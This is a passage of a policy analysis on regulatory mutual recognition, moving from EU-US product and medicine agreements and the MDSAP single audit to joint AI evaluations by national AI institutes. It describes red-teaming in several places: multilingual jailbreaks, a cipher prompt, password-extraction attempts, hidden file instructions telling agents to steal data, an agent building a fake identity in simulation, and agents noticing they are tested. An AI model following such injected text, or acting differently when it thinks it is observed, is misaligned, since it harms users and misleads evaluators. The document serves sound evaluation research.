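In Europe, manufacturers of ordinary electrical goods could declare their own products safe. In the United States, OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, required an approved laboratory to test many products used in workplaces. The annex therefore offered European exporters easier access to the American market but gave American exporters almost nothing new. Nicolaidis and Shaffer found that no American group pressed OSHA to implement the annex.

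The annex said that OSHA "shall rely on" European authorities to visit and review European laboratories. According to the European Commission (2003), OSHA insisted that it alone could assess the laboratories on site. In October 2000 it also began charging a fee to cover its costs.

OSHA also complained that European governments had put forward laboratories with little review, and that many of the applications were incomplete or not in English. The OECD suggests that a joint committee with more goodwill could have solved these problems. Instead, the EU suspended its obligations under the annex, blaming the United States in its *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) for not following the agreed procedures. The Commission later proposed that OSHA accept manufacturers' own declarations for some electrical products, but OSHA rejected the proposal in 2010.

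The two sides had agreed on which rules the products must meet, but they disagreed over whether OSHA had to accept another government's judgment that a laboratory was competent.

The medical device annex had a similar problem, because the two sides never completed its trial stage. The annex covered only products of low or moderate risk, such as examination gloves, hearing aids and mechanical wheelchairs. European bodies were to send the FDA reports on manufacturers' quality systems and on the products themselves. The FDA would normally endorse these reports, but only from bodies that had submitted enough good ones during the trial stage.

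The OECD attributes the failure partly to the FDA's reluctance to change its approach or give up control. It quotes an FDA official as saying that the agency had "refused to compromise its mission of protecting health for balance of trade purposes". The agency also said it had not received enough money for the extra work. Its caution is understandable, because if the FDA had admitted a device that harmed American patients, Congress and the public would have blamed the FDA rather than a European laboratory.

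In 2004 the European Commission decided that agreements of this kind were no longer worth negotiating unless the two sides' rules were already closely aligned. It had also learned that a political agreement could not guarantee results when an independent agency had to carry it out. That year the EU and the United States reached a separate agreement on ships' equipment fairly easily, because both sides already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization.

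The OECD concludes that recognition is easiest in lightly regulated markets, where companies often have cheaper alternatives, such as declaring their own compliance. It would save more in heavily regulated markets, but regulators there must first align their rules and learn to trust each other. Tests of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons clearly belong with the heavily regulated products.

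### How medicine inspections gained recognition

The medicines annex covered good manufacturing practice, the rules for keeping a factory's products consistent and free of contamination. An inspector might check whether staff clean equipment properly between batches and investigate any batch that fails a test.

Under the 1998 text, each side first had to find the other's system equivalent. The systems had to be similar enough for one side's inspection report to show whether a factory met the other side's legal requirements, though their procedures did not have to be identical. The inspectorates also needed a record of consistent performance. To establish equivalence, the FDA wanted to study the EU's directives and each member state's laws, organisation and practices, and to train and inspect jointly with European officials, but three years was not long enough to do all this.

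The work resumed in the 2010s. A 2012 American law gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspectorates it found capable, and from 2014 its staff watched European inspectorates audit one another. The two sides have slightly different tasks under the amended annex of 2017, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), with the EU making an "equivalence assessment" of the FDA and the FDA making a "capability assessment" of each European authority.

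The EU had to assess only one American agency, the FDA, and confirmed in June 2017 that it had the capability, capacity and procedures to inspect at a level equivalent to the EU's. The FDA had to assess an authority in every member state. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the FDA had confirmed seven of today's 27 members by 1 November 2017, when recognition took effect. It reached 19 by the end of 2018 and finished with Germany and Slovakia in the summer of 2019, 21 years after the original agreement.

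The FDA had already approved all 27 countries for human medicines, but it needed more time for veterinary medicines, confirming 16 countries in May 2023 and the rest in May 2026. AI authorities should probably expect something similar. An institute that had shown it could test a model's hacking ability would still have to show that it could run a good biology evaluation.

### What the recognised reports are used for

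*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) describes the aim of recognition as letting regulators rely on each other's "factual findings" from inspections. The FDA accepts a European report as evidence when deciding whether a factory makes good-quality drugs, but it still makes that decision itself, as regulators do with chemical safety data.

Avoiding an average inspection still saves about $380,000, according to a report quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, so a hundred fewer inspections would save about $38 million. Since July 2019, European importers have also been able to skip their own tests on batches of human medicines made and tested in the United States, if each batch comes with the manufacturer's certificate.

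Both sides can still inspect factories in the other's territory. *Despite MRA*, an article from a trade site on manufacturing practice, is about how often the FDA still does this. One explanation is that routine recognition does not cover pre-approval inspections, which the FDA may carry out before it allows a new drug on the market. In December 2019, the two sides began planning to include these inspections, but they had put the work on hold by 2021. Human vaccines, medicines made from blood plasma, and experimental medicines also remain outside the arrangement.

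The agreement has widened in another respect. Since October 2025, European authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States, such as an inspection of a factory in India. They decide whether to do so case by case, based on the risk, and may then postpone their own inspection. The EU took this step only after a pilot programme, eight years after it began relying on FDA inspections inside the United States.

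### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) started as a pilot in 2014 and became fully operational in 2017. As SimplerQMS's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* explains, one audit covers the quality system requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. A quality system is the set of procedures a company uses to design and make its products, choose suppliers and handle complaints. The auditor checks these procedures but does not decide whether a particular pacemaker is safe enough to sell. The audit in Illinois's AI law likewise checks a developer's procedures.

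The requirements common to all participating countries come from ISO 13485, an international standard for device manufacturers' quality systems. The MDSAP audit model sets a fixed order for the audit, starting with management, then how the company measures and corrects problems, how it designs devices, and how it produces them. For each task within these stages, the auditor checks the common requirements first, then any that individual countries add.

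For example, an auditor can examine a manufacturer's complaint files once for several countries, because every country expects manufacturers to investigate complaints and report serious harm. The auditor then checks the files against each country's reporting deadline. If a device may have caused a death, the manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA, but only 10 days to tell Canada's regulator about a death there. If the company does not sell in Canada, the auditor can leave out the Canadian rule.

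A simple calculation shows where the savings come from. Suppose, for illustration, that the common tasks take four days and each country's additions take half a day. Five separate audits would take

5 × (4 + 0.5) = 22.5 days,

while the combined audit would take

4 + (5 × 0.5) = 6.5 days.

A sixth country would add only half a day. But if the common tasks took one day and each country's additions took three and a half, the combined audit would take 18.5 days, and the saving would hardly justify setting up the programme.

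The same is true of AI. Several authorities could share a virology benchmark and a record of exactly which model the evaluators tested. The EU might then add a test with stronger elicitation, or one that measures how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Sharing would save less work if these additions were large.

### How auditors grade faults

Five regulators could read the same report and disagree about how serious a fault was. An FDA policy therefore calls for auditors to use a common grading system, which an international group of device regulators and companies published in 2012.

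The auditor begins with two questions. One is whether the fault is in a part of the quality system that directly affects the device, such as design or production, or in a supporting part, such as staff training. The other is whether the auditor is seeing the fault for the first time or has found it in one of the last two audits that covered the same requirement. This gives a starting grade:

| | First occurrence | Repeat |
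|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect on the device | 1 | 2 |
| Direct effect on the device | 3 | 4 |

According to ComplianceOnline's *MDSAP Audit Process for Medical Device Manufacturers*, the auditor adds one point if the company has no documented process for the activity and another if it has shipped a device that did not meet requirements. The grade can therefore reach 6, and a grade of 5 or more indicates enough risk to require intervention.

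If a manufacturer of insulin pumps fails to test a design change properly, the fault starts at grade 3 because it directly affects the device. If an auditor found the same fault last year, it starts at grade 4, and if the company also shipped defective pumps, it rises to grade 5. The auditing organisation must then warn the regulators within five working days, without waiting for the full report. It must do the same if it finds three or more grade 4 faults, or signs of fraud or a threat to public health.

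The grade shows how serious a fault is, but each regulator decides how to respond. Canada could act against the manufacturer's certificate while the FDA sent its own inspectors. The grade is based on the type of fault and its history, so a trivial repeated error in production can get a higher grade than a new error that could kill a patient. The separate rule on threats to public health partly makes up for this weakness.

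### Who checks the auditors

Manufacturers hire and pay private organisations to carry out the audits, as vendors do in computer security. Medical device regulators try to prevent leniency by supervising the auditors directly. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Regulatory Authority Assessment Method* sets out how regulators assess an auditing organisation before recognising it and monitor it afterwards. They examine its offices and records and watch its auditors at work in factories.

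Individual auditors have to qualify too. According to FDA training material, they must be competent in ISO 13485, know the participating countries' specific requirements, and complete the programme's training. An expert in ISO 13485 who knew nothing about Brazil's requirements could not lead a complete audit of a company that sells there.

The regulators also specify the report's contents, which FDA guidance limits to information that the authorities need in order to use the report under their own legislation. An AI report format could follow the same principle, with each authority listing the facts its law requires it to know.

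### What each regulator does with the report

Canada relies on the programme most heavily. Since January 2019, a manufacturer has needed a certificate from the programme to sell any device there except the lowest-risk ones. The FDA accepts the programme's reports in place of its own routine inspections, but it still carries out inspections when it suspects a problem and some connected with the approval of high-risk devices.

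The other three regulators use the reports as evidence in their own procedures. Australia considers them when it decides whether a manufacturer meets its requirements. Brazil can use them in place of its own inspection when it issues a manufacturing certificate for a foreign factory, and Japan can use them to reduce or skip site inspections. A manufacturer with one good report may therefore still have to complete five sets of paperwork and wait for five decisions.

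By the end of the American fiscal year 2025, the programme had 15 recognised auditing organisations, according to MedDeviceGuide's *MDSAP Audit Preparation Guide*. The same guide counts 25,530 registered manufacturing firms under the FDA's oversight, so 15 is a modest number for a worldwide industry. Still, far fewer organisations can run a demanding biology evaluation of a frontier model.

Participation is weak evidence of quality, because companies must take part if they want to sell in Canada. Before the Canadian rule took effect, some smaller manufacturers complained about the cost. The programme is poor value for a company that sells only in Canada, since it must pay for an audit under international rules but has no other inspections to avoid. There is less evidence on whether the auditors find as many serious faults as government inspectors would. A good study would have auditors and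 government inspectors independently inspect the same factories, then compare their findings.

### Why the single audit worked better

The national additions cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1998 agreement also left each side's requirements in place. A more important difference was who checked the assessors. OSHA had to trust laboratories that European governments had reviewed, whereas the regulators in the single audit programme assess the auditing organisations themselves. Recognition of medicine inspections also began to work only after the FDA had assessed each European authority.

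The additions made the arrangement more efficient. Under the 1998 agreement, a manufacturer could have a product certified at home for both markets, but it might still need two sets of tests if the rules differed. The single audit combines the overlapping work in one visit. The audit plan also includes each regulator's own rules, so a regulator doesn't have to argue that another country's rules are just as good.

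The programme's members also promised each other less than the parties to the 1998 device annex had. The annex covered evaluations of products as well as quality systems, and the importing side normally had to endorse the reports. The single audit does not cover product approval, and each regulator decides what to do with the result. The regulators designed the programme themselves, so no trade ministry made promises on their behalf.

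This comparison has a large gap because the EU takes part in the single audit programme only as an observer. The programme has therefore never had to overcome the differences between European and American regulation that contributed to the 1998 annex's failure. The programme may also owe much of its success to Canada making the audit compulsory. The design looks promising for AI, but a voluntary version that included both the EU and the United States would be a harder test of it.

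One auditor's mistake in the single audit can mislead all five regulators. The FDA's power to inspect for itself when it suspects a problem helps protect against this, much like the AI Office's power to have a model retested.

### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, an assessment body established in a non-EU country may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products against EU rules. The foreign body must meet the same requirements as a European one or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under Recital 127, the Commission should actively pursue such agreements.

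Article 39 names no country and has no effect without an agreement. None of the six annexes to the 1998 agreement deals with AI systems as such, so an American assessor would probably need a new annex or a separate agreement. The 1998 agreement's joint committee can coordinate negotiations on new annexes, but the history of electrical safety suggests that the authorities supervising notified bodies should take part from the start.

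The article also applies only to high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates according to their use. A company selling a biometric identification system, for example, may need a notified body to assess the system. General-purpose models come under a different chapter, which does not use notified bodies. An agreement under Article 39 could therefore let an American organisation assess the biometric system, but it would not oblige the AI Office to accept that organisation's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra.

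OpenAI does not need an agreement between governments to offer SecureBio's results as evidence under the Code.

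## Joint tests by the international network of AI institutes

The EU's AI Office could give more weight to an outside tester's result if it knew that other competent testers would get the same result. Government institutes have studied this by jointly testing the same models and comparing their methods. The AI Office belongs to their network, along with bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

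The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the British technology ministry (DSIT), presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measuring AI. According to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency (NIST), the American institute also takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members with such different priorities can probably agree more easily on how to measure a model than on whether it is too dangerous.

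The network has published three joint exercises.

| Results published | Models | Subject | Languages | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Arithmetic, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | English, plus 13 others on one test | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards against five kinds of harm; cybersecurity | Ten | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
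| July 2025 | Two anonymous models for each subject | Agents' handling of private data and fraud; cybersecurity | Nine | Singapore, United Kingdom |

### Three institutes and one model

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They ran the evaluations on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. They chose public tests that were easy for a model of that size because they wanted to study the testing process, not the model.

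One test, GSM8K, consists of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. Even so, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the US test.

The institutes exchanged their code and reviewed the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on how much the model could write and to how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text. If the limit cuts off the reasoning too soon, or the program searches the wrong part of the text, a model that can solve the problem gets no credit. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about three-fifths of the mistakes it first counted were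 faults in the test. Britain's score was 94.8%, still 1.4 percentage points lower.

This error was unusually easy to find because two other institutes had run the same test, the right answers were plain numbers, and the technical staff met every week. A regulator that received only Singapore's first score would have had no reason to doubt it. The pilot does not show how much the choice of platform itself matters, because the institutes did not compare Inspect and Moonshot with every other setting held constant.

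For another test, SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts, with each writing its own. The model answers questions about a passage, but some of the answers are not in the passage, so the test also shows whether the model makes things up. The F1 score below combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gives).

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
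|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

None of these scores is wrong. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what a determined user could get after working on the prompt. For a dangerous ability, the American approach would better fit the EU Code's rule on elicitation. The Americans changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so it is unclear from the scores which change helped more.

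### Safeguards in ten languages

The American institute also gave the model questions in 14 languages during the pilot. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The test itself may have caused part of the gap, because the worked examples were in English even when the questions were not.

The February 2025 exercise shifted from testing ability to testing safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The jailbreaking prompts were meant to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, for example by revealing a password. Members translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, although they translated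 only part of the set for some languages. Singapore ran the tests using Moonshot, a third model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language graded them again.

The human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Scores in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of the English score. A regulator that saw only these averages might conclude that testing in English was good enough.

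The results for jailbreaking are less reassuring. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Japan's institute ran its own tests, in which attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. On a small set of privacy questions, the first model did better in Japanese by a single answer.

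English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. The models' overall scores in French and English were about one point apart, but these averages hid larger differences in both directions. In French, the models were 8 to 10 points worse at resisting jailbreaks and 6 to 8 points better at protecting private information.

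Results also depended on the kind of attack. In French, both models resisted more than 90% of attacks that disguised the wording of a forbidden request, but only about 20% of those that manipulated the format of the answer. A developer could therefore raise or lower a model's score just by changing the mix of attacks.

Some answers were safe only because the model had misunderstood the question. In one French prompt, the model was told to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked in a simple cipher to name the first crewed mission to land on the moon. It decoded this as a question about the largest country in the world. The model passed under the grading rules, but a more capable one might have decoded the question correctly and then broken its instructions.

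The models seldom answered Cantonese prompts in Cantonese. One replied entirely in English to half the prompts and entirely in Mandarin to another 42%. A test can therefore use Cantonese questions and still reveal little about how safe the model's Cantonese answers are.

The acceptable answer can also depend on the country. One prompt tested whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, fifty years after the year Eliot died. An answer that should fail a safety test in one country may thus be lawful in another. Canada could still reuse the models' answers, but it would have to grade them again.

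The exercise was small. Most results come from a single run, and many languages had only one or two graders. Some prompts kept English or Japanese names after translation, which may have confused the models. The two models are now old.

Later, limited evidence supports the same conclusion. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of another open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 75 harmful prompts in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog combined were unsafe. With only 75 prompts, the English result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. A small model graded all the answers, and the network's own results give reason to be wary of that grading.

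### Where automated graders went wrong

Automated graders matter for reuse because few authorities can pay people to read thousands of answers in ten languages. In the February 2025 exercise, the automated grader's results differed from human graders' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest for Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

A grader that rarely disagrees with people can still miss many unacceptable answers. Japan published a full breakdown for 400 of each model's answers. For one model, the grader agreed with people on whether 381 of the 400 answers (95%) were acceptable, but it missed 19 of the 30 that people had found unacceptable. For the other model, it missed 40 of 81. The grader never rejected an answer that people had accepted. An authority that relied on it would have concluded that 90% of the second model's answers were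 acceptable, when people had accepted only 80%.

The grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. It could also be too literal. One model had been told not to reveal the password "Delta012". When asked for it in French, the model replied that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The grader counted this as a successful defence.

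There were also signs of bias. In a Farsi story, a character with an Afghan name defended his town with illegal ammunition, and the grader rejected the story for endorsing illegal weapons. It accepted an English version with a hero called Caleb. One pair of stories is weak evidence, especially since the model wrote each separately, but a government could easily check for bias by changing only the names in a story.

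Human grading was also imperfect. French and English graders read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the details were specific enough to be useful. Korean graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again. The Japanese graders could see the automated verdict and which model had written each answer, which may have influenced them. In the next exercise, Singapore kept the automated verdicts off the main grading sheet.

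### Agents, fraud and private data

The exercise published in July 2025 tested two models acting as agents, a large closed one and a smaller open one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, covering fraud and leaks of private information. The tools were simulated, so no agent could send a real email or move real money.

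Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to do carelessly, such as publishing a list of tweets, one of which included a password.

On average across the nine languages, the larger model passed 46% of the tasks and the smaller one 23%. These rates are much lower than in the earlier exercise, but they don't measure safety alone, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. One simulated search tool did not accept the usual commands of the site it imitated, so agents that typed those commands made no progress.

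The results also showed no consistent pattern across languages. The larger model was safest in English, while the smaller one passed 24% of the tasks in English and 35% in French. With 156 tasks, a gap between two languages has to reach about ten points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller model's 11-point gap barely meets that threshold, and most of the smaller gaps in the exercise do not.

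The smaller model seemed 8 points better at protecting private information in Farsi than in English. After looking more closely, the Canadian institute concluded that this was only because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. Once the models began a harmful task, they often finished it in English but only partly completed it in Farsi. The institute expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. If they do, an authority that had accepted the favourable Farsi result would have to withdraw its acceptance.

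Translation also made it hard to keep the tasks identical. The translators had to decide which parts of a tool's code to translate, and if they changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool stopped working. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money, which makes the task more realistic for an Indian user but slightly less comparable with the original.

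Some agents also appeared to realise that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for a Social Security number, while warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. In the English tests, graders noticed at least two cases like this with the larger model and five with the smaller. If an agent behaves badly because it thinks nothing is real, the test may make it look more dangerous than it is. Graders would find it harder to spot the more familiar error, in which a model behaves well because it suspects a test.

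Two models served as automated graders this time, and they disagreed with people more often than the single grader had in the earlier exercise. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports average disagreement of about 23% for one and 28% for the other. Disagreement tended to be highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In some cases an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed the agent for starting, while an automated grader might pass it because it had not finished. Both graders were usually more lenient than people, although they were stricter for Mandarin.

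### Settings, tools and repeated attempts

The cybersecurity part of the exercise tested the effect of each setting separately. Institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. Each puzzle requires the agent to find hidden text by breaking into a program or decoding a file. Every agent normally had ten attempts at each puzzle, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands and Python programs.

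The choice of puzzles made the most difference. Model E solved 67.5% of the puzzles in the Intercode set but only 10.5% of those in Cybench, which is written for professionals. Model F solved 56.5% of Intercode and 8.2% of Cybench. An evaluator could therefore accurately describe Model E as solving two-thirds of hacking tasks or a tenth of them, depending on the set used.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, strongly affected only one of the models. At the highest temperature, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode as at the lowest, but its average score was 39% lower. Model F hardly changed, and the testers think this is because its other settings already limited its randomness. In the fraud and data tests, Korea tried eleven temperatures on another model and found no significant effect. Testers therefore cannot assume that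 a temperature suited to one model will suit another.

The published conclusions also name the wrong model for this finding. The detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues shows Model E losing accuracy at high temperatures, but their list of key findings attributes the loss to Model F, and UK AISI repeats the mistake in its summary. The mistake was not dangerous here, but an official who read only the summary would adjust the settings for the wrong model.

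Removing a tool had less effect than the testers expected. Without the Python tool, Models E and F usually ran Python through the command line, and without the command line, they ran commands from inside a Python program. The statistical analysis found no significant change in success. But on Intercode, removing the Python tool increased token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. With a tighter token limit, removing the tool could have lowered the scores sharply.

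Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Model E reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but it was mostly repeating ideas that had already failed. Model F tended to give up early. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could still hold back more capable models. The models of late 2026 can make much better use of a long attempt, so 2.5 million tokens can't be assumed to be enough for them.

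The number of attempts matters in two ways. It affects how precise the average is, and here five attempts gave nearly as much precision as ten. It also affects what the score means. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and Model E did so on 39. Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves a puzzle on 20% of its attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is

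1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

or 89%. A tester could report 20% or 89% from the same transcripts. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can try again without being caught, and the lower one if a failed attempt would set off an alarm.

Finally, some puzzles were faulty. One gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open ("encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py"), which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Another required a file from the internet that the agent could not reach. An automatic search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The agents could sometimes work around these problems, so they did not cause all of these failures, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

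### What a second authority can take from a score

Most of the errors in these exercises made a model look safer than it was. A short output limit, a weak prompt or a broken puzzle lowers the score for a dangerous ability. A lenient grader raises the score for safeguards. The main exception is the agent tests, where poor performance on harmless tasks also counted as failure. An authority that reuses a reassuring result should therefore check it more carefully than an alarming one.

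To do that, it needs the settings along with the score. For SecureBio's virology result on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, the AI Office would want the exact prompt, any worked examples, the temperature, the output limit and the rule for extracting answers. For an agent, it would also need to know which tools the agent had, how many attempts it made and how the tester combined those attempts. If a model did the grading, the Office would need to know how often people had checked the grades, in which languages, and how many unsafe answers the model had missed. Transcripts would be even more useful, because the institutes found the fault in Singapore's arithmetic score by reading them.

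Tests in English are better evidence of a model's abilities than of its safeguards. The pilot's model was most capable in English, and an attacker anywhere can write in English, so an English virology score is a reasonable guide to the most help a model could give, even for an authority in Tokyo or Nairobi. For safeguards, the weakest language matters most, because an attacker can choose it and use translation software. A jailbreak that works only in Japanese is therefore still a problem for Canada. Passing a safeguard test in English does not show much about a model's safety in other languages, so it is incomplete evidence even for an English-speaking country.

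No authority can test every language, so each could start with the languages its residents use, add a few in which earlier models were weak, and concentrate on jailbreaking, where the gaps were largest. Several authorities could also divide the languages among themselves, much as the network's members did, and share the transcripts.

### Better methods and no duty to accept results

The exercises improved the members' methods. After mismatched settings caused trouble in the pilot, the institutes agreed on prompts in advance for the cybersecurity tests of February 2025 and ran all the tests in Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with saving time and making the analysis more reliable. By February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI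 evaluations*, the members agreed that evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work and consider different languages and cultures. They had not agreed on how much information to share when it might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability, or on how flexible a common report template should be.

None of the exercises obliges a member to accept another member's findings. In its 2025 summary, the network warns against treating the results as evidence that a system is unsafe or fit for release. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the account by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The network has no equivalent of the OECD's binding decision on chemical data or the government inspections that support it.

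Unusually, the AI Office both helps to develop the network's methods and enforces a law that depends on evaluations. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the Office was one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. That experience should help it judge the evidence in a developer's Model Report, but it still has to decide for itself whether the evidence is good enough under the Code, regardless of the views of the Singaporean or British governments.

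Other members have had less practice at running models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of each member's work in the three exercises. The institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada translated, graded and analysed, but the record does not show either of them running a model. For the agent exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran and scored within its own framework.

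Adan and colleagues argue that contributing to a test does not give a country the means to repeat it or to pursue its own questions. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work. Their evidence comes from public documents, which may omit some work and do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles. Their argument still matters for reuse, because a country that cannot rerun a test has to trust the result. Unequal control is also a problem for quality, because the automated graders were least reliable in some of the languages whose speakers had the least control over them.

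The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, although it remains a member and hosted the San Diego meeting. Adan and colleagues had found no fourth joint exercise by October 2026. The network worked on written guidance for much of the year, and in July it completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guidance will give particular attention to agents.

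Joint testing has continued in smaller groups. British and American institutes have tested the same unreleased models, and in 2026 Singapore and South Korea followed up the agent exercise with their own test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents in the earlier exercise had mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The two institutes therefore gave agents 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee, and looked for five kinds of leak. In one, the agent fails to recognise that something, such as a password, is secret, and in another it overlooks who will be reading. Each institute contributed scenarios, tools and scoring criteria, so South Korea helped develop the method as well as translate.

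## British and American tests of the same unreleased models

In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed that their AI safety institutes would test advanced models together and share research and access to models, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. By the end of the year, the institutes had jointly tested two models before release, OpenAI's o1 and the upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute, then called US AISI, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute is now the AI Security Institute and is still known as UK AISI.

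### The joint tests of 2024

US AISI and UK AISI tested Sonnet in four areas: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* explains that they ran separate tests during a limited period of access and gave Anthropic the findings before the release. They worked together on methods and interpreting the results.

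The test of o1 left out safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also reports that several other agencies helped the American team, including the National Security Agency on hacking and the National Institutes of Health on biology.

The table gives the main scores, each alongside the best older model's score on the same test. In the hacking tests, a task counted as solved if any of the model's ten attempts succeeded. The "apprentice" tasks require the skills of someone with one to three years of professional experience.

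| Test | Institute | New Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

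The two institutes' hacking tests ranked o1 and Sonnet in opposite orders. In the American test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including three cryptography puzzles that no other model solved, and Sonnet solved 14. In the British test, Sonnet scored ten points higher than o1. An authority that accepted only one of these results would have had a misleadingly simple picture of which model was more dangerous.

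Neither gap is large for tests of this size. The British result comes from 13 tasks, so each task is worth nearly eight percentage points. Sonnet's score on the apprentice tasks rose from 36% in November, when there were 14 tasks, to 46% in December, when there were 13. The full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) also gives inconsistent scores for o1 on these tasks, with 46%, level with Sonnet, in its summary of the hacking results and 36% in its detailed results.

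The American institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. Sonnet did much worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had suitable software. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model. Both institutes easily got past Sonnet's safeguards using public jailbreaks, and UK AISI also used some of its own.

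The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model was safe to release. In their report on Sonnet, they said they expected users to find better techniques than the testers could in the time available (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The version of o1 they tested lacked some of its final safeguards and had trouble using tools, so both teams had to adapt their software.

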